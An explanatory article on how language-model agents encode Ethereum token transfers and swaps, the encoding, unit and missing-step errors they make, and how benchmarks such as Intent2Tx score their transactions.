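# How language-model agents get blockchain transactions wrong: encoding, units and missing steps

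## How an instruction becomes a signed transaction

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads a request, calls other software, reads the result and chooses the next action. Developers now connect these agents to cryptocurrency wallets, so a person can type "send 5 USDC to Alice" or "swap 500 USDC for ETH" and leave the rest to the agent. USDC is a digital token that its issuer, Circle, backs with dollars. ETH is ether, the native currency of the Ethereum blockchain. The agent has to turn the request into a transaction, which is a signed instruction that a network of computers carries out exactly as written.

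The agent may encode the call incorrectly, state an amount in the wrong unit, skip a preparatory step, set no limit on the price, or act on a mistaken assumption about what the wallet holds. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, contrasts a bad request to a weather service, which returns wrong information, with a bad transaction, which can lose the money permanently.

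### Accounts, keys and tokens

Ethereum is a ledger of accounts, each with an address of 40 hexadecimal digits. *Ethereum accounts*, a page of the network's developer documentation, explains that whoever has an ordinary account's private key, a secret number, controls that account. A contract account has no private key. It is controlled by a smart contract, a program at its address that runs only when a transaction or another contract calls it.

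The coins never leave the ledger, so a person owns the key, and a wallet is an application for using it. As Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Web 4.0*, an ordinary account has one key, which must sign every transaction individually. A recent change to Ethereum loosens this by letting such accounts run contract code as well. Algithami calls signing power a bearer asset. Anyone who has the private key can use it for everything in the account, whereas a web service can issue a password that works only for certain actions.

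Each account has a field that stores its ether balance. A token is a smart contract that keeps a table of addresses and amounts, so token balances are stored in that contract and not in the holders' accounts. For example, "Alice has 5 USDC" means that the USDC contract's table shows that amount beside Alice's address.

*ERC-20* (Vogelsteller and Buterin, 2015) defines the set of functions that most Ethereum tokens share. `balanceOf` returns an address's token balance. `transfer` moves tokens from the caller to another address. `approve` lets another address spend the caller's tokens up to a stated amount, `allowance` returns how much of that amount remains, and `transferFrom` moves tokens under that permission. The contract counts tokens in whole-number base units, and `decimals` gives the number of decimal places used to convert between those units and the amount shown on a screen. USDC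 uses 6 decimal places, so 5 USDC is 5,000,000 base units.

### What a transaction contains

A transaction is a short list of fields, which *Transactions*, another page of the same documentation, sets out:

- `to` is the address that receives the transaction. If a contract lives there, the contract's code runs.
- `value` is an amount of ether, in wei, the base unit of ether (a 1 followed by 18 zeros makes one ether).
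- `data` holds the calldata: bytes that tell a contract which function to run and with what arguments. The contract's ABI, a published description of its functions, gives the rules for writing them.
- `nonce` is the transaction's serial number within the sending account. Only one transaction with a given number can ever execute.
- The fee fields cap what the sender will pay.

Ethereum measures computation in units of gas, and the sender pays for each unit in ether. A plain transfer of ether uses 21,000 units. At 200 gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit, the fee is 0.0042 ether. The fee is due in ether even when the transaction moves another token, so a wallet with 500 USDC and no ether ordinarily cannot send any of the USDC. If a contract's code needs more gas than the sender allowed, the transaction reverts, which undoes its effects but does not refund the fee.

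To carry out "send 5 USDC to Alice", the transaction must go to the USDC contract, because only that contract can change USDC balances. The transaction's `value` is zero, and Alice's address appears in the calldata as the first argument of `transfer`. An easy mistake is to put Alice's address in `to` and 5 in `value`, which would send her five wei of ether, a negligible amount. Adding a token transfer in `data` would not fix this, because an ordinary account has no code to run it.

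A token payment carries two addresses, and mixing them up can lose the tokens. By June 2024, people had lost at least $83.6 million of tokens by sending them to contracts that couldn't handle them, according to *ERC-20 Token Standard*, an introduction on ethereum.org. The most common mistake is sending tokens to the token's own contract.

The contract's address also depends on the chain. Circle's *USDC Contract Addresses* lists more than thirty blockchains. The address on Ethereum begins 0xA0b8, while the one on Base, another chain that runs the same kind of contracts, begins 0x8335. An agent that recalls the Ethereum address and uses it on Base will call an address that has no USDC contract.

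### Approval and swap

The instruction "Swap 500 USDC for ETH" normally takes two transactions. The user swaps with a decentralised exchange, a set of smart contracts that trade from their own reserves. The user calls one of these contracts, the router, which must collect the USDC.

The user first sends an approval, a transaction that permits the router to spend up to 500 USDC. This limit is called the allowance. The user then calls the router's swap function, and the router takes the tokens with `transferFrom` during the swap. The approval is needed because an ERC-20 transfer does not notify the receiving contract. If the user sent the tokens directly, the router could not determine whose they were or what to do with them.

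A new approval overwrites the old allowance, and an earlier allowance may already be large enough. Cobo, which sells a wallet for agents, therefore gives agents a recipe of "up to 2" transactions. The agent reads the allowance, approves a new one only if the existing one is too small, and then swaps.

What does the exchange do with the second transaction? On Uniswap, one of the best-known exchanges of this kind, a pool holds reserves of two tokens, and Uniswap gives the pricing rule as

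x · y = k,

where x and y are the two reserves and k must not fall after a trade. Suppose a pool holds 2,500,000 USDC and 1,000 ether, which puts the price at 2,500 USDC per ether. A trader adds 500 USDC. To keep the product constant, and leaving out the pool's fee, the pool must pay out

1,000 × 500 / 2,500,500 ≈ 0.19996 ether,

a hair under the 0.2 that the starting price suggests. With 50,000 USDC the payout is about 19.6 ether where the starting price suggests 20. The shortfall is the price impact, the worsening of the price by the trader's own order.

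The price depends on the pool's reserves when the swap executes, and other people's trades may have changed those reserves since the quote. Swap functions therefore take a minimum output and a deadline as arguments. For example, `swapExactTokensForETH` in Uniswap's older router takes the input amount, the minimum output, the route through the pools, the recipient and the deadline. The transaction reverts if the output would be below the minimum or the deadline has passed.

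For a wallet that has sent seven transactions so far, the two instructions come out like this:

| Field | Send 5 USDC to Alice | Approval for the swap | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| `to` | USDC contract | USDC contract | Exchange's router |
| `value` | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `data`, in words | Transfer 5,000,000 base units to Alice | Let the router spend up to 500,000,000 base units | Take 500,000,000 base units; pay at least the minimum in ether to this wallet before the deadline |
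| `nonce` | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The serial numbers guarantee that the approval executes before the swap, but not that it succeeds. If the approval reverts, the swap still runs, but it reverts too because there is no allowance.

Uniswap's *Swapping API Integration Guide* describes a variant called Permit2, in which the user grants an allowance to an intermediary contract and then authorises each use by signing a message that is not sent to the chain as a separate transaction. This is awkward for an agent because signing a message can be enough to give away tokens. The guide also describes endpoints that batch several calls together.

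### From draft to finality

A transaction begins as a draft, an unsigned list of fields. The agent, its owner or a checking program can still discard the draft at no cost.

Next, software with access to the key signs the transaction. The signature covers the fields, so changing the amount or recipient afterwards invalidates it. The signing software can be separate from the model. *EVM-QuestBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a test set-up in which the model writes the draft and another program signs it, and the model never sees the key. A signed transaction can be kept without being sent, but this is risky because anyone with a copy can broadcast it as long as its nonce remains unused.

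Broadcasting puts the transaction in a pool of pending transactions, which is usually public. The sender can then stop it only by signing another transaction with the same nonce and a higher fee, such as a payment of zero ether to their own account. Only one of the two can execute, so the replacement cancels the original if it gets into a block first. But blocks come every twelve seconds, so an agent that needs a minute to notice its mistake will usually be too late. A swap with a deadline expires if it waits too long, but an ordinary transfer has no such limit.

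Then a validator, one of the computers that maintain the chain, puts the transaction in a block and executes it. The transaction either takes effect or reverts, and the sender can no longer cancel it.

Finality, the point after which validators will not replace the block, comes later. According to Edgington, who coordinates Ethereum's work on faster finality, validators must first vote in two rounds, each of 32 slots of 12 seconds. Finality therefore takes at least 768 seconds, and an average of 960 for a transaction. Undoing a finalised block would cost attackers at least a third of all staked ether, almost 13 million ETH.

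A block can still drop out of the chain during the sixteen minutes between inclusion and finality, but the sender can't count on that time to undo a mistake. The sender cannot cause a block to drop out, and Edgington notes that the transactions in a dropped block usually return to the pool and enter another block automatically. The interval matters more to the recipient, and to an agent deciding whether a payment has gone through. For that purpose, the Ethereum Foundation's *Fast Confirmation Rule* offers a signal after about 13 seconds, assuming that messages between honest validators arrive within the slot and that at least 75% of the stake is honest. ChainSafe's *Fast Confirmation in Lodestar*, which describes the feature in one of the programs validators run, calls it experimental and says it does not replace finality.

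In practice, then, the last dependable place to catch an agent's error is before the signature.

### Who writes what

Systems differ in who holds the key. Algithami classifies them largely by this, from systems that only read and analyze data, to those that draft transactions for someone else to execute, to agents that sign on their own. Systems also differ in how much of the draft the model writes, which determines which mistakes are possible. There are four common arrangements for dividing this work.

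**The model writes raw bytes.** It produces the target address and the calldata as hexadecimal digits. The calldata for a simple token transfer has 136 digits: 8 for the function selector, which identifies the function, and 64 each for the recipient and the amount. The model can make every kind of mistake with this method. The chain will catch a few of them, since a call to a nonexistent function normally reverts, but a wrong digit in the amount produces a valid instruction to send a different amount.

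**The model writes named fields.** Ordinary program code, called a transaction builder, then turns those fields into a correctly encoded transaction. For example, a Uniswap endpoint takes a sender, a recipient, a token and an amount and returns the calldata for a payment. This approach removes nearly all encoding errors, but the builder will still encode a wrong recipient if the model supplies one. Whether unit errors remain depends on how the fields are defined, particularly whether the amount should be written as "5" or "5000000". A builder that handles one call at a time also would not normally reject a swap that lacks an approval.

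**The model writes a script that uses a library.** Yang and colleagues test this approach. Given an instruction such as "Swap 0.1 BNB to USDT" (BNB is the native currency of another Ethereum-like chain), the model writes a short program with ethers.js, a standard library for Ethereum, and the benchmark runs it on a forked chain, a private copy of the real one. The library does the byte-level work. A script can also look up a token's decimals or an allowance instead of relying on the model's memory, which is an advantage over a form. But the library encodes whatever function description the script contains, so if the model misremembers an argument type, the library produces a well-formed call to the wrong function. The script can also have ordinary bugs. Yang and colleagues say that failures commonly come from calldata, unit conversion and missing prerequisites, the conditions that must hold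 on the chain before a transaction can succeed. Of their 107 tasks, 45 need several steps, typically three.

**The model picks a ready-made tool.** The Uniswap guide describes a service with separate calls to check the approval, get a quote and build the swap. The service finds the route and writes the calldata, which developers must never modify. Their own application handles the nonce, signature and broadcast. This takes the most work away from the model, but the caller still has to supply token addresses, chain numbers and amounts in base units. The guide's troubleshooting advice includes checking that the amount is in wei, not ether. The caller should also fetch a new quote if the last one is more than 30 seconds old. A model can still skip the approval check or call the right tools in the wrong order.

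Base's *Uniswap Plugin* has an agent fetch unsigned calldata with one tool and submit it with another. If the model has to copy that long string from the first tool's output into the second tool's input, it could make a mistake and reintroduce the encoding errors that the service was meant to prevent.

None of the four arrangements determines which Alice the user meant, or whether the wallet still has 500 USDC after the last trade. Unless another program looks these up, the model supplies the answers, and the downstream code will encode them correctly even if they are wrong.

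## What it means for a transaction to be correct

An agent asked to "swap 500 USDC for ETH" can produce a correctly encoded transaction and still get the request wrong. Testers use three standards to judge whether a transaction is correct. They can compare it with a reference, which is a known good answer to the same request. They can run it and see whether it succeeds. Or they can look at what changed on the chain and judge whether the user got what they asked for.

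These standards can't be ranked from least to most strict. A transaction can differ from the reference and still do exactly what the user wanted, and one that succeeds on the chain can send money to the wrong recipient.

### Reverts and silent errors

When a transaction reverts, it fails on the chain and undoes its own effects, so the sender loses only the fee. Usually a contract causes this deliberately by checking a condition, such as whether the router has a large enough allowance, and stopping if it does not hold. *EIP-140* (Beregszaszi and Mushegian, 2017) defined the instruction that contracts use for this, which aborts execution, rolls back the changes made so far and can return an error message. Before that, a contract could abort only by running out of gas or hitting an invalid instruction, and either way the sender paid for all the gas they had allowed. Now the sender pays only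 for the computation done up to the failure.

The sender learns the outcome from the receipt, a record that the network produces for each executed transaction. *EIP-658* (Johnson, 2017) proposed the status code that receipts now carry, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that reads a 0 knows that no tokens moved, and it can correct the draft and try again.

A silent error, which gets a 1, is a transaction that succeeds on the chain but does something other than what the user asked. A simple example is a payment of 5 USDC to the wrong Alice. The USDC contract checks that the sender has the tokens, but it has no information about which Alice the user meant.

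Some silent errors produce a transaction that succeeds but does nothing. Solidity's *Expressions and Control Structures*, a page in the documentation of the main language for Ethereum contracts, warns that a call to a nonexistent contract always succeeds on Ethereum. Solidity's compiler therefore adds a check to contracts that call other contracts, but a transaction sent straight from a wallet skips that check. If an agent uses USDC's Ethereum address on Base and no contract lives there, the transfer gets a status of 1, the sender pays the fee and Alice receives nothing. An agent that reads only the receipt will tell its user that it has paid her. A wrong function name is safer than a wrong address, because a call with a wrong function name normally reverts.

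The status code also covers only the top-level call, the one the transaction itself makes. The contract it calls may call several others. According to Solidity's documentation, the language's low-level call functions return `false` when an inner call fails and let the outer contract continue. If the outer contract ignores that value, the receipt shows success even though part of the transaction failed.

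Running a transaction and checking its status therefore misses every silent error, by definition. In a test, comparing the transaction with a reference would flag most of them, but it would flag harmless differences just as readily, and an agent at work has no reference. Only the third standard, which compares the changes in balances and permissions with the request, distinguishes a silent error from a correct transaction.

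### Where the standards disagree

OpenBlock Labs' *Text-To-Transaction*, a 2025 benchmark, gives each request one canonical transaction and compares the agent's answer with it. This is reasonable for a plain token transfer, where there is hardly any choice to make, but not for a swap, because many exchanges will trade USDC for ether. If the canonical transaction goes through Uniswap and the agent picks a competitor at practically the same price, the comparison marks the answer wrong even though the user has no reason to care.

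Correctness can also depend on timing. Suppose the agent gets a quote of 0.2 ether and writes a faultless swap, but the price moves 3% against the user before a validator executes it. If the swap has a minimum output 1% below the quote, it reverts. Under the execution standard, this is a failure, though the user is probably glad of it. If the swap has no minimum, it succeeds and delivers 0.194 ether. Whether that is a wrong effect depends on how much slippage the user would have tolerated, which the request didn't specify.

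So the same bytes can be right at one moment and wrong at the next, which limits what a trial run, or simulation, can show before signing. Alqithami calls simulation the primary control for narrowing the gap between what a user intends and what happens on the chain. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026), which tests guards for agents' transactions under changing conditions, gives it less weight because "a simulation is evidence about the wrong state" once the chain has moved on. In its tests, a language model reviewing transactions for attacks prevented 58.3% of them, with or without the simulation. But the reviewer flagged one kind of attack every time, a large swap with a minimum output of zero, before any price had moved. It was judging what the transaction could do, which is a stricter version of the third standard than checking what it did in one run.

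Nobody can write a reference transaction for a request like "help me trade some tokens", an example from *DeFiFlowBench* (Kumar, Arora and colleagues, 2026). Any swap would pass the execution standard, and the request states no effect to compare the result with, so the right output is a clarifying question. Kumar and colleagues developed their benchmark with 120 requests, of which 15 are too vague or contradict themselves, for example by asking for a transfer between chains with the same source and destination. They score a confident answer to one of these as a failure. Their own system asked for clarification on nine of the twelve such requests in a later test set.

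"Swap 500 USDC for ETH" is also vague, though less so, because it doesn't specify the chain, the exchange, the deadline or the worst acceptable price. If an agent asked about all of these, using it would be no easier than filling in a form. Kumar and colleagues take a workable approach. Their system fills in missing protections, such as a slippage limit or an expiry time, with cautious defaults, and asks when it would otherwise have to guess what the user wants to trade or where it should go. Researchers have not agreed on how to score an agent's choice between using a default and asking. *Measuring Where Intent Gets Lost in Agentic Smart Contract Synthesis* (2026) lists this as future work, along with scoring whether each transaction an agent sends matches its user's request.

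### Intent2Tx: requests reconstructed from past transactions

*INTENT2TX* (Pan, Li and colleagues, April 2026) is a benchmark that applies all three standards, the last of them approximately. Pan, Li and colleagues started from 1.03 million calls that people and programs had made on Ethereum over 300 days, from March 2025 to January 2026. They collected the published source code and ABIs of the contracts involved and kept successful, top-level calls to contracts whose code was public. After decoding, 29,921 of the 64,424 candidates were usable.

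Each became a single-step item. The reference answer is a set of named fields that a transaction builder can encode: the contract's name and address, the function, every argument with its type and value, and the amount of ether. Most items are transfers or swaps, but others cover lending, staking, votes on proposals and other uncommon actions.

The records contain no requests, so Pan and colleagues had a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, write what the user might have said for each decoded transaction, such as "Burn my NFT position with ID 950002". They checked some of the output by hand. For another 1,575 multi-step items, they grouped transactions that the same account sent within a short time and joined the requests with "then" or "and".

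The method's great advantage is that the amounts and contracts are real, but we still don't know what the original users wanted. A request written by a model that has already seen the answer will tend to contain what the answer needs, in roughly the right terms. *Measuring Where Intent Gets Lost in Agentic Smart Contract Synthesis* describes the same problem in the related task of writing contracts, where measuring intent would require people to write down their requirements before any implementation exists.

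The reconstruction can also be wrong. In one published item, the request gives a time of 13:26:51 GMT on 5 May 2025, but the deadline in the reference is a timestamp for 12:06:51 on 3 May. A model that followed the request exactly would not match the reference.

Keeping only successful transactions also means that every item has an answer that once worked, so no item calls for a refusal or a question. The models' instructions require structured output "only, no explanations", so a model that asked which token the user meant would score zero.

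The multi-step items are easier to plan than they look. Pan and colleagues criticise EVM-QuestBench for requests that resemble step-by-step traces, but joining one request per transaction produces something similar. For example, one item asks the model to send an amount of one token and then an amount of another to the same address. The payments are independent, and the request states both.

### Scores for matching the reference

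Pan and colleagues compute four scores for each answer and combine them. In the formulas below, a condition in square brackets counts as 1 if it holds and 0 otherwise.

- Format: F = [the answer is valid JSON], JSON being a standard text format for named fields.
- Logic: L = 0.4 × [same address] + 0.4 × [same function] + 0.2 × [same contract name].
- Arguments: P is the average of s(k) over every argument name k that occurs in either the reference or the answer, with the ether amount as one more entry. Each s(k) is 0.4 if the name is there, plus 0.3 if the type matches, plus 0.3 if the value matches.
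- Exact match: A = [L ≥ 0.8 and P = 1].

The final score is 0.1F + 0.3L + 0.2P + 0.4A. An answer can meet the 0.8 threshold with the wrong contract name, but not with the wrong address or function, and every argument must be exactly right. For a multi-step item, each score is averaged over the steps, so a two-step sequence with one correct step still earns half an exact match, even though completing half the sequence on the chain may achieve nothing.

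The researchers tested 16 models, including OpenAI's GPT 5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and several small open models. They gave each one an address book of about fifty common tokens, exchanges and other contracts, so as not to penalise it for poor memory. This is fair, since a working agent can look up an address, but it means the scores leave out misremembered addresses, one of the likelier ways to send money to the wrong place.

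Without examples, the models' exact-match scores on single steps ranged from 0.00 to 0.06, with GPT 5.2 highest. The best score on multi-step items was 0.11, from Claude Opus 4.5. When each model received three similar items with their answers, exact match rose to between 0.19 and 0.42 on single steps, with Gemini 2.5 Flash highest, and to between 0.10 and 0.32 on multi-step items. Claude Opus 4.5's logic score on single steps rose from 0.53 to 0.87, and its argument score rose from 0.51 to 0.90.

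The combined score is a poor guide to correctness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.37 without examples, even though only about 1% of its answers were exact matches.

But the exact-match rate is misleading too, in the opposite direction, because it can mark a correct transaction as wrong. The recipient's field is `_to` in one item, `to` in another and `recipient` in a third, because the programmers of those tokens chose different names. The names make no difference on the chain, since the function selector depends only on the function's name and argument types, and calldata contains the arguments' values but not their names. If the reference has `_to` and `_value`, and a model writes `to` and `_value` with the same values, the two transactions are identical byte for byte, but the exact match is lost. P also falls to 0.5, because only `_value` and the ether amount match among the four entries averaged,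 which also include `_to` and `to`.

Deadlines cause the same problem. A swap on Uniswap's older router needs one, and the reference uses whatever second the original trader's software picked, which most people would never put in a request. The exact amount can also be impossible to recover from the request. For example, one request gives the amount as 15,107,747.49 of a token called SPELL, but the reference amount has many more decimal places.

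Much of the gain from examples could therefore come from learning which names a given contract uses. The way Pan and colleagues chose the examples makes this more likely. They ranked past items by the overlap in their contract-and-function pairs, which is the number of pairs two items share divided by the number that occur in either. For two single-step items, the overlap is 1 if they call the same function on the same contract and 0 otherwise. But the contract and function are a large part of what the model is supposed to work out. If the pair for a test item came from its reference answer, the examples revealed that part of the answer. A deployed agent would have to search by the wording of the request and might gain less from examples.

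### Running the transactions on a forked chain

To judge answers by more than their wording, the researchers also ran the single-step ones. They encoded both the reference and the model's answer, then executed each on a forked chain set to one block before the original transaction. They recorded whether the model's answer executed successfully and whether its effects on accounts, such as changes in token balances, matched those of the reference to within 1%. They excluded items whose reference failed on the fork.

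Each cell in the table gives the figure without examples first, then the figure with them. The last column is calculated from the execution and same-effect figures, assuming that every answer with the same effect also executed. For GPT 5.2 without examples, 0.618 of answers executed and 0.541 had the same effect. The

difference, 0.077, is the share of all answers that executed but had a different effect, which is 12.5% of those that executed.

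| Model | Exact match | Executed | Same effect | Wrong effect, as a share of executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 0.06 / 0.39 | 0.618 / 0.744 | 0.541 / 0.697 | 12.5% / 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.01 / 0.41 | 0.513 / 0.729 | 0.472 / 0.706 | 8.0% / 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.05 / 0.41 | 0.681 / 0.733 | 0.605 / 0.702 | 11.2% / 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.01 / 0.42 | 0.662 / 0.713 | 0.616 / 0.692 | 6.9% / 2.9% |
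| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 / 0.19 | 0.221 / 0.505 | 0.208 / 0.492 | 5.9% / 2.6% |

Claude Opus 4.5 matched the reference about 1% of the time without examples and had the right effect 47% of the time. The two rates come from somewhat different sets of items, but sampling differences would not explain such a large gap. Pan and colleagues conclude that exact match substantially underestimates the models, and these results strongly support that conclusion.

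Out of 1,000 single-step requests, GPT 5.2 without examples would get 541 right. Another 382 would fail to execute, and either the encoder or the chain would report the failure. The remaining 77 would execute without a reported error but do something other than what was requested. With examples, that number falls to 47. Across all 16 models, the share of executed transactions with the wrong effect ranges from 4.0% to 12.5% without examples and from 1.3% to 6.3% with them. GPT 5.2 has the highest share in both cases. With examples, it also has the highest execution rate, so choosing a model by execution rate would select the one whose executed transactions are most often wrong.

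Not all of these would upset a user. For example, a swap that returned 2% more than the original would presumably count as a mismatch. Some of the failures to execute are also artefacts of the test. For a swap originally made in November 2025, Claude Haiku 4.5 set a deadline in March of that year, and the router rejects expired swaps. Neither the request nor the model's instructions gave the date, and an agent with access to a clock would not make that mistake.

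The fork starts one block before the original transaction, when the original wallet holds the tokens, has ether for the fee and has already granted any allowance the transaction needs. A model is therefore not penalized for leaving out approvals. If a model sells a token through a different exchange, however, the transaction will often revert, because the wallet has approved only the exchange its owner used. The fork was meant to give credit for alternative routes, but it can't do so for many swaps.

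The test also runs on a fork where almost nothing changes, so the price never moves after the quote. A swap with a minimum output of zero therefore ends with the same balances as one with a sensible minimum, and the test cannot distinguish them.

A check that compares only balances would pass an approval for the wrong amount, because an approval changes an allowance and leaves every balance alone. It would also pass some calls that do nothing. On one multi-step item, the small model Ministral 14B lacked the addresses of the contracts it needed and filled in the null address (all zeros). No contract exists there, so both calls would have succeeded on the chain without doing anything. Pan and colleagues did not execute multi-step answers, so their execution rates don't reflect errors of this sort or show how often a sequence that starts well fails partway through.

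Without examples, the two Gemini models have the highest same-effect rates of all 16, and the cheaper Flash beats Pro. This ranking is suspect because Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the requests and may interpret its own phrasing more easily. With examples, the advantage disappears and Claude Opus 4.5 leads.

### Training on past transactions, and newer models

Pan and colleagues also used their data to fine-tune Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest fixed. The training sets grew in seven steps from 200 items to 28,776, and the other 1,145 items served as a fixed test set. Logic and argument scores improved with more data, and exact match was still rising at the largest sizes. The share of well-formed answers fell slightly, which the researchers attributed to the more varied structures in the larger sets.

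Every training set included all the categories of action, so a test item could easily involve a contract that the model had already seen. In a stricter experiment, the model was trained on six common categories, including transfers, swaps and lending, and tested on five others. The model improved on NFTs and on vaults, which are contracts that invest pooled deposits. It stayed weak or got worse on governance, on supplying funds to exchanges and on the miscellaneous category, and in several categories it produced noticeably more malformed answers. We would expect these results if the training mostly taught the model how to use particular contracts. Such training may be enough for an agent that uses only contracts it was trained on, but it gives little reason to trust the agent with a new one.

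All these scores describe models available by early 2026, and their makers have since replaced the leading ones. The closest test of later models, by Kumar and colleagues in September 2026, used two small ones, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 mini. The models had to lay out a trade as a graph of connected steps with all its settings. Without guidance on structure or safety, Gemini produced a complete plan for 5% of 75 requests and GPT produced none. These figures, like Intent2Tx's exact-match rates, depend on agreement with a structure the researchers wrote in advance.

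Kumar and colleagues also ran the trades they could extract on a simplified exchange, where the same Gemini model had a "safe rate" of 67%. The two figures are compatible because trades blocked by a check and orders that never filled count as safe, so an agent could score 100% without completing a swap.

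## Errors in encoding the call

In Pan and colleagues' test, a program turned each model's answer into calldata, so no model could get the bytes wrong. An agent that writes calldata directly must encode every digit according to the ABI's rules. Some errors cost only the transaction fee, but others send the money to an address nobody controls.

### "Send 5 USDC to Alice" in 68 bytes

Suppose that Alice's address is 0x5aAeb6053F3E94C9b9A09f33669435E7Ef1BeAed. The agent has to call the USDC contract's `transfer` function, and it builds the calldata in three steps.

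1. It writes the function's signature, which is the name and the argument types without spaces: `transfer(address,uint256)`. It puts this text through Keccak-256, a hash function that turns any input into a random-looking number of 32 bytes. The first four bytes of the result, a9059cbb, are the function selector.
2. It adds Alice's address, which has 20 bytes, and puts 12 zero bytes in front to make 32.
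3. It adds the amount. 5 USDC is 5,000,000 base units, or 4c4b40 in hexadecimal, and zeros in front again make 32 bytes.

With a space after every eight digits for legibility, the result is:

```
a9059cbb
00000000 00000000 00000000 5aaeb605 3f3e94c9 b9a09f33 669435e7 ef1beaed
00000000 00000000 00000000 00000000 00000000 00000000 00000000 004c4b40
```

That makes 68 bytes, or 136 digits, of which 82 are padding zeros.

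Solidity's *Contract ABI Specification*, which sets out these rules, states that the encoding is not self-describing. The ABI encodes an address exactly like a whole number, so nothing in the second line marks it as an address. The contract interprets each 32-byte word only by its position.

The function signature also has to be exact. Programmers often write `uint` as shorthand for `uint256`, but hashing `transfer(address,uint)` instead of `transfer(address,uint256)` produces a selector that matches no function in a standard token.

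### Lists, offsets and lengths

An address or a number always fills one word. A list or a piece of text can have any length, so in its place the ABI puts an offset, the distance in bytes to where the data starts. The data comes after all the other arguments and begins with its length.

The swap of 500 USDC for ether needs this because one argument of `swapExactTokensForETH` is a list of addresses giving the route through the pools. The route ends in wrapped ether, a token version of ether that the pool holds and the router converts back to ether before paying.

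| Bytes after the selector | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0–31 | Amount to sell | 500,000,000 |
| 32–63 | Minimum output, in wei | 198,000,000,000,000,000 |
| 64–95 | Offset of the route | 160 |
| 96–127 | Recipient | The user's address |
| 128–159 | Deadline | A time, in seconds since 1970 |
| 160–191 | Length of the route | 2 |
| 192–223 | First token | USDC's address |
| 224–255 | Second token | Wrapped ether's address |

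The calldata now has 520 digits, and about 360 of them are padding.

Lists inside lists are harder to encode. One of Solidity's examples encodes two arguments, `[[1, 2], [3]]` and `["one", "two", "three"]`, in twenty 32-byte words. Seven of the words are offsets, seven are lengths, and only six hold the numbers and text. An inner offset counts from the start of the list that contains it, not from the start of the calldata, so whoever writes the bytes must track several starting points. Such nesting is not unusual. Uniswap's newer router, for example, takes a list of commands, each with its own encoded arguments.

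### What each slip does

A wrong selector usually makes the call revert. There are about 4.3 billion possible selectors, so a random one has about a 1 in 86 million chance of matching any function in a contract with fifty functions. *The Deception Delta* (2026) tests whether language models can spot malicious contracts from their bytecode. One of its contracts is designed to steal tokens, but its hand-assembled token call uses a non-standard selector, so it can't take anything from a standard ERC-20 token.

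Some contracts accept calls that match none of their functions. The wrapped ether contract treats such a call as a deposit of any ether sent with it, so a garbled transfer with a `value` of zero succeeds but does nothing.

A wrong selector is dangerous when it belongs to another real function. `approve` (selector 095ea7b3) takes an address and an amount, just like `transfer`. If an agent means to let the router spend 500 USDC but writes the selector for `transfer`, it sends the router 500 USDC and gets nothing in return. The agent does less harm if it means to send Alice 5 USDC but writes the selector for `approve`, because this only gives her permission to take the 5 USDC, though she may never find out.

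If an agent reverses the two arguments of `transfer`, the contract reads 5,000,000 as the recipient and Alice's address as the amount, about 5 × 10^47 base units. No wallet has that much, so the call reverts. An approval doesn't check the balance, so the same mistake succeeds and gives an enormous allowance to an address that almost certainly has no owner. The later token swap then reverts because the router still has no allowance. Reversed arguments are a bigger risk when each value is plausible in the other's place. If a function takes the token to sell and then the token to buy, reversing them can sell the wrong token, provided the wallet holds both and has approved both.

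A wrong offset nearly always makes the call revert. For example, an agent might count the route's offset from the start of the calldata, including the selector, and write 164 where the table has 160. The router would then start reading four bytes too late and read a length of 8,589,934,592 addresses. The calldata is far too short for that, so the call reverts. But a call with a wrong length can still succeed. If an agent sends a payroll contract a list of three recipients and amounts but writes its length as 2, the contract would pay the first two people and normally ignore the remaining bytes.

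The effect of miscounting the zeros depends on how many are extra or missing. One zero too many or too few leaves an odd number of digits, which can't form whole bytes, so ordinary wallet software rejects the draft. Two extra zeros in front of the amount push its last two digits out of the word. The contract then reads 4c4b instead of 4c4b40, ignores the leftover byte and pays Alice 0.019531 USDC. If two zeros are missing, the calldata is a byte short, and contracts compiled with Solidity 0.5 or later revert. Older contracts could read the missing byte as zero, which would multiply the payment by 256, to 1,280 USDC, if the wallet had that much.

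When an agent is asked to send Alice 5 USDC but puts her address in the `to` field and leaves `value` at zero, the transaction succeeds but transfers nothing. The same happens if the agent gets a digit wrong in the USDC contract's address. If the agent puts Alice's address in `to` and also converts the 5 into wei and puts it in `value`, Alice receives 5 ether, worth 12,500 USDC at a price of 2,500 USDC per ether.

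A wrong digit in the recipient's address is the worst of the simple errors. Any 20 bytes make a valid address, so the USDC contract sends the tokens there without returning an error, and almost certainly nobody has the key needed to move them again.

### Does one wrong byte lose the money?

OpenBlock Labs gave calldata the most weight in their 2025 benchmark because "one wrong byte breaks everything". They also made the milder claim that a single wrong byte can cause permanent loss. The calldata for the transfer to Alice is short enough to check both claims. Each of its 136 hex digits could change to any of 15 others, which gives 2,040 possible single-digit errors. The table assumes the wallet holds 500 USDC.

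| Digits that change | Possible slips | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Selector | 120 | Reverts |
| Padding of the address | 360 | Reverts or makes no difference, depending on the contract's compiler |
| Alice's address | 600 | 5 USDC go to the wrong address |
| Padding of the amount | 870 | 854 revert because the amount exceeds the balance; 16 pay Alice between 21.78 and 273.44 USDC |
| Amount | 90 | Pays Alice between 0.81 and 16.53 USDC |

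Of the slips, 29% lose the payment, 5% pay Alice the wrong amount, and the other 65% cost at most the fee. The milder claim is right, but the stronger one is right only if "breaks" includes a harmless revert. The percentages describe the encoding, not how models behave, since a model is much more likely to get some digits wrong than others. They also depend on the wallet's balance. If the wallet held a million USDC, more of the slips in the amount's padding would go through.

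### Address checksums

Ethereum has a partial defence against wrong digits in an address. John D. Cook's *Retrofitting error detection* (2025) explains that addresses originally had no checksum, which is extra information that lets software detect a typing error. Adding digits for a checksum would have broken existing software. But addresses are written in hexadecimal, which uses the letters a to f, and Ethereum accepted these in either case, so the choice of which letters to capitalise could encode the checksum.

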